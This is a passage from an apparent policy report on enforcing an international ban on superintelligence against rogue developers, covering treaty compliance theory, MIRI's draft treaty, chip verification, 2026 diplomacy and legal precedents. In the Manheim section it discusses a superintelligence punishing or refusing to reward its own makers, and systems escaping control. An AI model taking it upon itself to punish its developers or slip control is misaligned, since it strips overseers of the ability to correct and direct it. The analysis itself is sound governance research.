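Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties, but think this is mainly because most treaties ask for little. They imagine a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. Its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless. In the same way, states may avoid signing treaties that would need strong enforcement.

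A treaty is deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. They can sustain a 5% cut if each threatens to suspend cooperation for two rounds after a violation. Even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets deeper.

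Both sides cite the regulation of oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge, but discharges were over three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules agreed in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, but compliance was almost perfect. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes's approach emphasise that the new rules made violations easier to see. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine.

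The tanker rules are an encouraging example of controlling private companies through their equipment. But a tanker has to enter a port to do business, and officials can inspect it there. They wouldn't get that chance with a secret data centre, which doesn't have to go anywhere.

The dispute matters less for AI if governments face an assurance problem, because technical help and reassurance might then be enough to secure compliance. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if states are rarely tempted to cheat. But governments that expect to win the race would have to give up a great deal under a ban, so we can infer little about whether they would obey one from good compliance with undemanding treaties.

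Technical help would be wasted on a haven, which may never have signed the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest that a treaty could be stricter if it admitted only states unlikely to defect. This would work poorly for AI because it would leave out the countries most likely to become havens.

### Manheim's proposal

Downs and colleagues say that a punishment must hurt a state at least as much as it could gain by cheating. This is enough in their tariff example, where the other side sees every violation. If governments stop only some defectors and there is no reward, the penalty has to be at least

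*F* = *B*(1 − *d*) ÷ *d*.

A penalty equal to the gain is then enough only if *d* is at least 50%. If *d* is 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the gain.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (13 October 2026), Manheim proposed a public agreement that defectors should lose more than they gain. He expects the superintelligence that a defector builds to impose the punishment. If that system shared most people's values, he argues, it would recognise treachery and could punish its makers or refuse to reward them. Anyone thinking of breaking an agreement would know this beforehand. With enough publicity, the agreement would appear so often in training data that developers could hardly hide it from the system.

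The proposal is meant to penalize developers that succeed, which ordinary enforcement may be unable to do. Suppose a developer believes there is a probability *s* that the system would take away its whole gain *B* and impose a further loss *k*. Finishing is then worth (1 − *s*)*B* − *sk*, so it stops being attractive when *s* reaches *B* ÷ (*B* + *k*). If *B* is $10 billion and *k* is $2 billion, *s* has to be about 83%. If the developer puts *s* at only 50%, finishing is still worth $4 billion, and governments would need a *d* of 98%, instead of 99%, to deter the small firm.

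The developers most likely to defect have reasons to estimate that *s* is low. Manheim concedes that a misaligned system, or one that simply did what its makers wanted, might ignore the agreement. He replies that building either would be foolish and self-defeating. But a developer seeking money or power may want an obedient system and believe it can control one. The proposal would give that developer another reason to train its system to obey.

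Someone who believes that delay leads to deaths might expect a wise system to approve of what they did. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity may not want any personal advantage that the system could take away.

The agreement would take few resources and might influence people at large companies who expect to build a system with good values. Manheim claims only that it could shift incentives "at least marginally", and he accepts that companies and countries would still have to agree on the rules. The agreement would not protect against a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe, because a system that escaped control would have no reason to enforce it.

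## What proposed agreements would do about outsiders

Manheim's proposal leaves punishment to a machine that nobody has built, but other proposals rely on tools governments already use, such as inspections, export licences and sanctions. The most detailed is the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, and mostly different ones would apply to stopping a start-up in a haven and stopping a secret group at home.

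The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and at first have only those two members. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and keep the limits up to date. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

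Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if those offers fail. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status complicates any treaty with Beijing. They suggest it could declare itself bound by the agreement and let inspectors in, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

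### Limits on training

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would require permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body could pause the run if the model developed worrying abilities.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these have open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using such models, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

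That seems doubtful for small developers. According to the draft, sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, assuming a low-precision number format that doubles the chips' speed. At that rate, they would pass 10²³ FLOP after 73 days. The secret group in case (d) could therefore break this limit in under three months on chips it is legally allowed to own, and no one could detect the violation from the chips themselves. The group couldn't train a frontier model from scratch, since 10²³ FLOP is under 2% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. But it could change an existing model considerably, for instance by training it to hack.

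### Finding the chips

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved them. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, which would make it harder to hide a working chip by reporting it as scrap.

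Inspectors would work continuously at the declared sites. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gave the same results. Owners could still run existing models, but they would have to switch their chips off if the technical body couldn't tell whether they were training new models.

The definition of a cluster can cover the volunteers in case (c). Chips count together if they are in the same place, share a very fast connection, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Volunteers in twenty countries whose computers added up to more than 16 H100s would therefore have a single cluster, even if none of them owned more than a gaming PC. The cluster would have to be in a declared facility, which is impossible for a network of home computers, so the volunteers could not legally pool that much hardware. Each host state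 would still have to find the volunteers in its territory and stop them.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Many illegal clusters would therefore be too small to find reliably, and some would still be dangerous. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 23 days.

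Private citizens might also build a cluster from "loose" chips that nobody has registered. The draft asks governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but it doesn't require a register of every chip. A buyer could collect seventeen chips, one more than the limit, by buying them one at a time, and no one is expected to monitor those sales. Scher and colleagues decided against stricter rules because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the large clusters, and they hope informants will report new clusters.

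### Researchers and informants

Better algorithms would let small clusters do what now takes large ones, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, decentralised training, and better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks could continue.

Members couldn't fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The draft gives the example of a company in one country with an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and would make each country responsible for the activity in its own territory. This would affect the start-up in case (b) even if the country sheltering it never signed. Its investors might live in London and some of its engineers in California, where the authorities could prosecute them.

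Every member would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers and could penalise them. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted work, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview all 5,000, but not the millions or tens of millions of people who have some technical knowledge of AI, about 70,000 of whom attend the main AI conferences. The draft acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

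Informants could expose projects that officials miss. Under the draft, members would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, including suppliers and relatives, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Companies couldn't enforce confidentiality agreements against informants. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but worry that this would look like bribing citizens to betray their countries.

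Informants are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance that someone reports the project is 70% if it has thirty people and 18% if it has five. The chance for the smaller project would be lower if all five were committed to the cause.

If there was credible evidence about a suspected site, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty inspections a year. As written, the agreement requires the Council to decide unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both governments would also run their own intelligence operations, which would partly make up for the veto. The veto is a serious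 weakness if a government is protecting the large company in case (a). It matters less for the secret group, because a government that wanted to catch the group would have no reason to block an inspection, and its police wouldn't need the Council's permission to search a building.

### Countries that stay out

The draft would put economic pressure on states that stay out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-party states and anyone based there. They would need the technical body's authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, defined as those made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in most modern phones and laptops. A state that stayed out to protect one AI company might therefore need the coalition's permission to import ordinary electronics.

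Two gaps would remain. The haven would keep the chips it already had, although these would wear out after some years, and its start-up could rent chips in member countries over the internet. The technical body would monitor those rented chips, and Scher and colleagues say members could ban such rentals if necessary.

A country could also join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave, so sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus even between members. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it couldn't build superintelligence afterwards.

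MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the treaty, describes what members could do if all this failed. Given credible evidence that "a state or actor" was trying to build superintelligence, they could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. In extreme cases they could carry out a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the project stopped. Except in an emergency, they would also have to try everything else first. The Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. (Whether such attacks would be legal is a separate question.)

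Because the article covers actors as well as states, a coalition could use it against a private company in a haven. An asset freeze could hurt a founder with money abroad, and a visa ban could strand staff who wanted to go home. Neither measure would affect a secret group whose members nobody could identify.

### What the draft leaves unsaid about private groups

Scher and colleagues name two threats, non-party states and secret state-backed projects, and both involve governments. They mention private individuals mostly in passing, as buyers of loose chips or as researchers who might break the rules. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could treat a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

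One rule applies directly to private developers, requiring a government that discovers an illegal training run in its territory to report and halt it. But the dispute procedure is the same for a government that hid a project and one that failed to find it. When another member raises a concern, the government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If it has never heard of the group behind the project, it may need much longer to investigate. The Council can then demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions.

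Fear of punishment could discourage governments from reporting the secret groups they find. A government that finds one after two years may fear that other members will accuse it of having known all along, so it might shut the group down without telling anyone. The other members would then never learn how the group got its chips, or whether it had partners abroad. A promise not to punish governments that report promptly would reduce this problem, though a government could abuse the promise by pretending to discover its own secret project just before inspectors found it.

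Scher and colleagues may have said little about private groups because they expect the law to stop most of them. They write that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and that legal restrictions would "dramatically hamper" rogue actors. This is plausible for most researchers, because a ban would end public funding, lawful careers in the field and conferences on forbidden topics, and people who work alone usually make slower progress. But a group like the one in case (d) would need only a few researchers who are willing to break the law.

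They also admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert state-backed project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A private group's project could force the same choice.

### Three other designs

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions if their regulation of AI met agreed standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries supervise their airlines. Certified countries could put pressure on the governments of uncertified ones by refusing to import goods that depended on AI from them or to sell them specialised chips.

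A haven would then risk all its trade in AI products for the sake of one start-up, and its other companies would have reason to complain. Certification is less useful against a secret group, because a country with good laws and competent inspectors could pass the audit without knowing that the group existed. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a secret military project, one of the main dangers that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

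The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published its Plan A in July 2026. The plan would track chips and later end the release of new open-weight models. The timing of that cut-off matters because if open models were still only a few months behind closed ones, a developer could start from a near-frontier model and keep using it indefinitely.

In the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim instead to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would license exports of high-end chips and track where the chips are, and the chips could have built-in features that check their location. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. None of this forbids a large company from building superintelligence. To prevent that, Hendrycks and colleagues rely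 mainly on rival states threatening to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the others.

The table applies the four designs to the four test cases.

| Developer | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Jurisdictional certification | Superintelligence Strategy (nonproliferation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Large company in a signatory state | Inspectors watch its chips, unless its government protects it | Tracking makes it harder to hide chips | Its government must supervise it or risk losing the certificate | Protects its weights from theft but doesn't limit its training |
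| (b) Start-up in a haven | No new chips, pressure on the haven, force as a last resort | Tracking makes it harder to obtain chips | The haven loses trade and chips | Export controls limit its chips |
| (c) Volunteer network | Pooling more than 16 H100-equivalents is illegal, but police must find the members | No newer open models after the cut-off | Certified states must police their own members | Little effect on home computers |
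| (d) Secret group | May own sixteen H100s, and informants are the main danger to it | No newer open models after the cut-off | The host may pass its audit without finding the group | Harder to buy chips in bulk or steal weights |

All four designs would make it harder for the start-up to get the large number of chips it needs. They are weakest against the secret group, which can begin with a few chips and a model it has already downloaded. Plan A's cut-off would at least stop the group from getting better models each year, which neither inspections nor trade limits would do alone.

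Some of these measures would work well together. Certification would give a haven a reason to cooperate before anyone considered force, and chip tracking would help even a poorly run government notice a large cluster. But the measures require different degrees of agreement. A few chip-producing countries could start tracking exports now, while MIRI's draft would require the United States and China to accept each other's inspectors in their data centres.

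### Why verification studies assume a state

Most research on verification is about how governments could check on one another. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to oversee AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips. It lists features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

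There are good reasons to plan for a violator backed by a state. A government can forge export records, keep inspectors out of a military base and pay hundreds of engineers to defeat a security feature, and its own police won't investigate it. The United States and China would also be unlikely to sign if inspections could catch a start-up but not the other government. And until recently, almost no one but a state or a very rich company could afford a frontier training run.

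Some of this work would also help against weaker violators. If a government laboratory can't break the lock on a chip, a start-up probably can't either. Records of chip sales would expose a private buyer as well as a ministry, and informants can report any employer. A private group may be easier to catch than a state in one respect, because a willing host government can get a search warrant. Scher and colleagues point out that governments could require owners to report their clusters, examine sellers' financial records and interview technicians who build data centres.

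Other methods depend on the violator's cooperation or its fear of punishment. Cameras and power meters work at sites that their owners have declared, and a rogue developer won't declare its site. According to Scher and colleagues, *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chips that enforce rules remotely and can withstand tampering by competent states that would face major consequences if caught. A government might leave such a chip alone because it feared losing a treaty. A group with nothing to lose could keep trying on one chip after another until it succeeded, so any chips it could get would need to withstand more attempts, even though the group has fewer engineers.

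Those chips also don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues weren't aware of significant progress since the 2024 estimate. They hope engineers could add such features to existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips, whereas replacing old chips with new ones might take four years. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors at declared sites, which makes finding undeclared sites even more important.

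Verification studies also tend to judge success by whether a government can be confident that its rival is complying. By that standard, missing a cluster of 500 H100s may be acceptable, because a state trying to win a race would need far more. But a rogue developer could perform 10²⁴ FLOP on those 500 chips in just under seven weeks. Inspections that reassure the United States about China could therefore miss a private group, especially as better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs.

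### What exists in November 2026

None of the four designs is in force. Governments and companies made three new arrangements on AI between September and November 2026, and none includes a way to punish a developer that ignores it.

The White House accord of September leaves audits to the boards of the companies that signed it and does nothing about developers that didn't sign.

The dialogue between the United States and China is potentially more important, because MIRI wants these two governments to lead its coalition. They agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state agency Sputnik quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. Each side would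 be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

A warning channel would be useful if either government discovered a rogue developer. For example, if American intelligence noticed an unexplained data centre in western China, Washington could ask Beijing about it, and Beijing might find a project it hadn't known about. But Beijing would have no obligation to look, let inspectors in or close the project.

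The dialogue resembles an early stage of the path that MIRI proposes. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI to attack targets such as critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would wait until later to negotiate limits that each could verify. The two governments are now building a channel, but they haven't announced a joint system for tracking chips or any arrangement to notify each other of training runs.

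After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump seemed open to going further. He announced that they would implement some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The White House didn't respond to a request for more details about the agreement. In the same week, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on the most advanced systems. A narrower deal against outsiders might appeal to him more, since it would let both countries keep their lead.

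France organised the third arrangement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists ten companies that joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States didn't sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

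The signatories of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The declaration notes that frontier models cross national borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. President Macron's other two priorities, quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), were better sharing of alerts after serious incidents and making developers accountable for their models.

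Developers also agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A company's shutdown mechanism can't switch off a copy that a volunteer has downloaded.

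The declaration could still become more useful. It remains open to new supporters, and Britain plans to give AI a prominent place in its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. One of the ten companies is Hugging Face, which hosts open models, so a later version could cover what such sites may publish. But Japan's prime minister emphasised after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. If some monitor very little, developers who want to avoid supervision could move to those countries.

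The existing means of enforcement belong to individual states. The US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

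These controls show that a government can deny chips to a customer abroad and limit what that customer rents in a third country. A coalition would need the same powers against the start-up in case (b). But Washington is using these powers against China, which MIRI's draft would make an equal partner in enforcement. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, American licences alone won't keep chips from a haven, because the start-up could buy from Chinese suppliers unless Beijing also refused to sell.

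## Precedents for making states answer for private actors

Export controls work on a chip seller because its own government can fine it or jail its managers. A treaty, by contrast, generally binds only the states that sign it, so a start-up that trains a forbidden model hasn't itself violated an agreement between the United States and China. The agreement affects the start-up only if some state has promised to control it and then passes laws, sends inspectors and prosecutes.

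International law holds individuals directly responsible for a few crimes, such as genocide. MIRI suggests in its draft that governments could treat a deliberate attempt at superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which would add it to these crimes. But international courts have no police, so a state would still have to make the arrest.

How much a state must do depends on what it has promised. Some treaties make a state answer for a private act as if its own officials had committed it, even if the state carefully supervised the people involved. More often, a state owes only reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, and is at fault only if it failed to take that care.

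### How much care a state owes

A government isn't normally responsible for what people do just because they live in its territory. It is responsible for its officials and for anyone acting on its orders. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice ruled the next year that the attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had broken the law by failing to protect the embassy. The court also found that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it. A state that merely leaves an AI start-up alone is in Iran's position before that endorsement. Other states could not accuse it of building superintelligence, but they could accuse it of carelessness if it owed them a duty of care.

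In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained what such a duty involves. A company that wants to mine the deep seabed, outside any country's waters, needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. The tribunal decided that the sponsor must make the best possible effort but need not guarantee success. It said the standard rises with the risk of the activity and can change as scientific knowledge improves. A state also fails in its duty if it uses incomplete evidence as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger.

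By this standard, a government would owe a great deal of care over a superintelligence project on its territory, and it couldn't use disagreement among experts about the danger as an excuse. But a government that searched hard for the secret group in case (d) and didn't find it would have met its duty of care, so the group could finish its project even if every state complied. The seabed rules also make a sponsoring state liable only after damage has occurred, which would be too late if the system killed everyone.

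The tribunal also warned against havens, which it called "sponsoring States 'of convenience'". It held that poor sponsors have the same general responsibilities as rich ones, because otherwise companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were lightest. But it could not bind states outside the convention, and the most powerful country in the world, the United States, has never joined. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had explored the seabed through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied to mine it under American law instead.

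It is unclear how much care states are already obliged to take over AI. The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky argues in a September 2026 Sonntagsblatt interview, *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, that human rights law obliges governments to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unknown. But she says that no international treaty covers high-risk AI, as treaties do for other high-risk technologies, and that the law hasn't settled whether the company, the state or both should pay when AI does serious harm across a border. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that researchers have made more progress on preventing harm from AI than on deciding who is liable for it.

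Luo (2026) suggests that states could exercise due care by regulating the companies that sell or rent out computing power, which can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access. The rules would be stricter where the harm was more severe or likely, where the risk was known, and where the provider had more control. This would make the duty more concrete, because other governments could ask a haven fairly precise questions, such as whether its cloud companies check who rents thousands of chips. Luo doesn't claim that the cloud companies themselves have duties under international law, so this approach also relies on the host state.

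### Private companies in space

The strictest rule about private actors came out of a Cold War argument over whether to allow them in space, which lies outside every state's territory. The Soviet Union thought only states should operate there, and one Soviet draft would have reserved all space activities "solely and exclusively" for them. The United States wanted companies to take part and, according to Dula (1979), undercut the Soviet position by chartering a satellite company, the Communications Satellite Corporation.

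The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) describes a compromise that let companies operate in space but made states answer for them. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party internationally responsible for its "national activities", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also need authorisation and continuing supervision from "the appropriate State Party". Many lawyers think this goes well beyond due diligence, so that a company's breach counts as its state's breach even if the state supervised it carefully. A separate article makes states liable for damage done by objects they launch, which gives them a financial reason to supervise. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over Canadian territory in 1978.

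The treaty doesn't specify which state is the appropriate one. A draft that a UN working group accepted in August 1966 assigned the job to "the State concerned", which is no clearer. If a company from one country launches from another, both states might be responsible, or each might leave the job to the other.

Enforcement is up to national regulators, who license launches and satellites. The treaty had 104 parties in 2017, and Orbital Radar's *Outer Space Treaty Explained* now counts 118. Companies have very rarely defied their regulators, but Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, did. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to approve four of its satellites because it feared they were too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway the following month, on an Indian rocket. The commission caught the company only after the satellites were in orbit. It later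 settled the case for $900,000, and Swarm went on to get licences for more satellites.

Article VI mainly addresses governments' unwillingness to police companies, because a government can't dismiss a company's conduct as none of its business. It also helps governments learn what companies are doing, because companies must apply for permission, though it does little about a company that never applies. A secret launch programme would be very difficult to run because rockets are easy to see and leave from few sites, but a training run is silent and can take place in an ordinary-looking building.

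In 1967, only the United States and the Soviet Union mattered much in space, and once they agreed on the Outer Space Treaty, most other countries followed. This is encouraging for an AI treaty, because the United States and China have a similar lead in AI. But the space treaty came before there was much of a private space industry, so few companies had anything to lose, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrict some of the world's most valuable firms. If it also made states fully responsible for rogue developers, governments would have even more reason to keep quiet about any secret group they found.

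### Pirate radio

From the late 1950s, entrepreneurs anchored ships off the coasts of northern Europe and broadcast pop music to countries where the state controlled radio. The best-known station, Radio Caroline, began broadcasting off the east coast of England in 1964. The ships stayed just outside territorial waters and flew the flags of countries such as Panama. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has jurisdiction over it. The British government knew where Radio Caroline was and wanted to close it, but had no legal power to board the ship. International radio regulations already banned such stations, but the flag states did little to enforce the ban.

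The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) got round this by leaving the ships alone and going after everyone on land who helped them. Each party promised to punish people who set up or ran an offshore station, and anyone who knowingly collaborated with one. Collaboration included:

- supplying, maintaining or repairing equipment
- providing food, fuel or other supplies
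- transporting people or goods
- ordering or producing material for broadcast, including advertisements
- selling advertising services for the station's benefit

People could still help a ship in distress. Each state applied the rules to anyone who broke them on its own territory and to its own citizens at sea, so no government needed Panama's cooperation.

National police and courts handled enforcement. Most of the stations off Britain's coast had closed by the time its law took effect in August 1967, because they couldn't survive without British advertisers. About six weeks later, the BBC gave listeners a legal alternative by starting its own pop station, Radio 1, and it hired many of the pirates' presenters. In terms of the earlier model of defection, the government had raised the reward for complying as well as the chance of failure.

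Radio Caroline kept broadcasting with supplies from the Netherlands, which hadn't joined the agreement, until March 1968, when a Dutch company that ran its supply boats towed away both its ships over unpaid bills. Caroline returned in the 1970s and, with long interruptions, was still broadcasting in 1990. The Netherlands joined only in 1974, and other countries were also slow. Overheid.nl's *European Agreement for the prevention of broadcasts*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that France ratified in 1968, Germany in 1970 and Greece in 1979. The supply ban shut down most of the industry within months, but stopping Caroline, the most persistent station, took more than twenty years, partly because the Netherlands stayed out for so long.

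This agreement is the closest precedent for the start-up in case (b). It dealt with the incapacity of states that wanted to act but couldn't reach the ships, and it made the flag states' unwillingness matter much less. An AI version would make it a crime in every signatory state to knowingly finance a rogue developer, sell it chips, repair its machines, rent it computing power or recruit for it. MIRI's draft includes several of these measures.

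The 1965 agreement also didn't require states to punish their citizens for what they did on another country's soil, a gap that an AI treaty would need to close. Britain didn't have to punish a British mechanic who repaired a pirate station's transmitter in a Dutch port, although it was free to pass a stricter law. The equivalent today would be a Californian engineer who moves to the haven and works there. To stop people like that, signatories would have to prosecute their citizens for work done abroad, and would usually have to wait for them to come home.

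An offshore station was also unusually vulnerable. It had to broadcast to make money, so anyone with a radio could find it, and it needed regular deliveries of fuel and food. A data centre needs most of its foreign supplies once, when it buys its chips, so a supply ban imposed after that would work slowly. Governments could tolerate Radio Caroline for decades because it only played records and occasionally interfered with other stations, but if a rogue AI developer finished its system, they might not get another chance to stop it.

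### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs home to Pakistan and became a leading figure in its nuclear weapons programme. From the late 1980s, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Their network had people or suppliers in places including Dubai, Malaysia, Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Turkey.

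Khan's network split the work so that each piece looked fairly harmless. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of precision components, and its owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, after a tip from American and British intelligence, the authorities stopped a German-owned ship carrying some of these parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

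The host states failed in different ways. Malaysia apparently didn't know what the factory was making, and until 2010 it had no export control law that clearly covered the parts. Pakistan's government said that Khan had acted without its knowledge, but many foreign experts doubted this because the army guarded the programme so closely. If they were right, Khan was not really a rogue, because his government had chosen to ignore what he was doing or even to take part in it.

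The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) summarises the resolution as requiring every state to adopt and enforce laws to stop non-state actors from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the means of delivering them. States must also guard dangerous materials and control their borders and exports. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in such work, which is close to this report's definition of a rogue developer.

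The resolution's advantage is that it binds every UN member, including countries that would never have signed an equivalent treaty. The Security Council can do this when it acts against a threat to international peace. A similar resolution on AI would legally require a haven to close down the start-up in case (b), even though the haven had never joined the agreement.

Making states do their duty is harder. The Council's 1540 Committee collects their reports and matches countries that need help with others that can provide it. It also records each country's laws and other measures in a table. The committee's *1540 Matrices* stresses that these tables don't prejudge any discussion of whether a state is complying. The committee can't fine anyone, and it can't send inspectors unless it is invited.

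The committee completed its latest comprehensive review in 2022. A UN briefing during the review noted that Mozambique had just become the 185th of the UN's 193 members to submit a first report on what it had done. UN figures from March 2023 show that the other eight had still not reported, more than eighteen years after the reports were due. Only 38 states, about one in five, had ever submitted a voluntary plan for putting the resolution into practice. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, and VOV World reports that the next comprehensive review is due after the first five years.

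A first report may show only that a country has a relevant law, not that its customs officers could recognise a centrifuge part. It is also unclear what the resolution has prevented. No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but that was also true before 2004, and intelligence agencies had broken up the Khan network before the resolution existed.

Resolution 1540 therefore mainly helps states that are unable to control private actors. It gives countries like Malaysia a reason to pass the laws they lack and someone to ask for help with them. It could also make governments slightly better informed, because officials who license exports learn more about what local factories make. It does nothing about a government that passes the right law and then pardons someone who breaks it.

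Khan's customers were also states, and only states had the money and territory for an enrichment plant. A rogue AI developer could use what it built without selling to a state. Suspicious orders would be harder to spot, because thousands of legitimate companies buy AI chips, while enriched uranium has few lawful buyers. A resolution on AI would also need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 2004 none of them wanted terrorists to get nuclear weapons, and none had a large private industry that the resolution would shut down. An American government opposed to any "globalist regulation" could veto one on AI.

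### The Financial Action Task Force

Criminals who want to hide money look for the country with the weakest checks, much as a rogue AI developer would look for a haven. In 1989 the G7, a group of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to combat money laundering. It issues 40 recommendations to governments, including that they criminalise money laundering and make banks identify their customers. None is legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Experts from other countries visit to check both the laws and how well they work.

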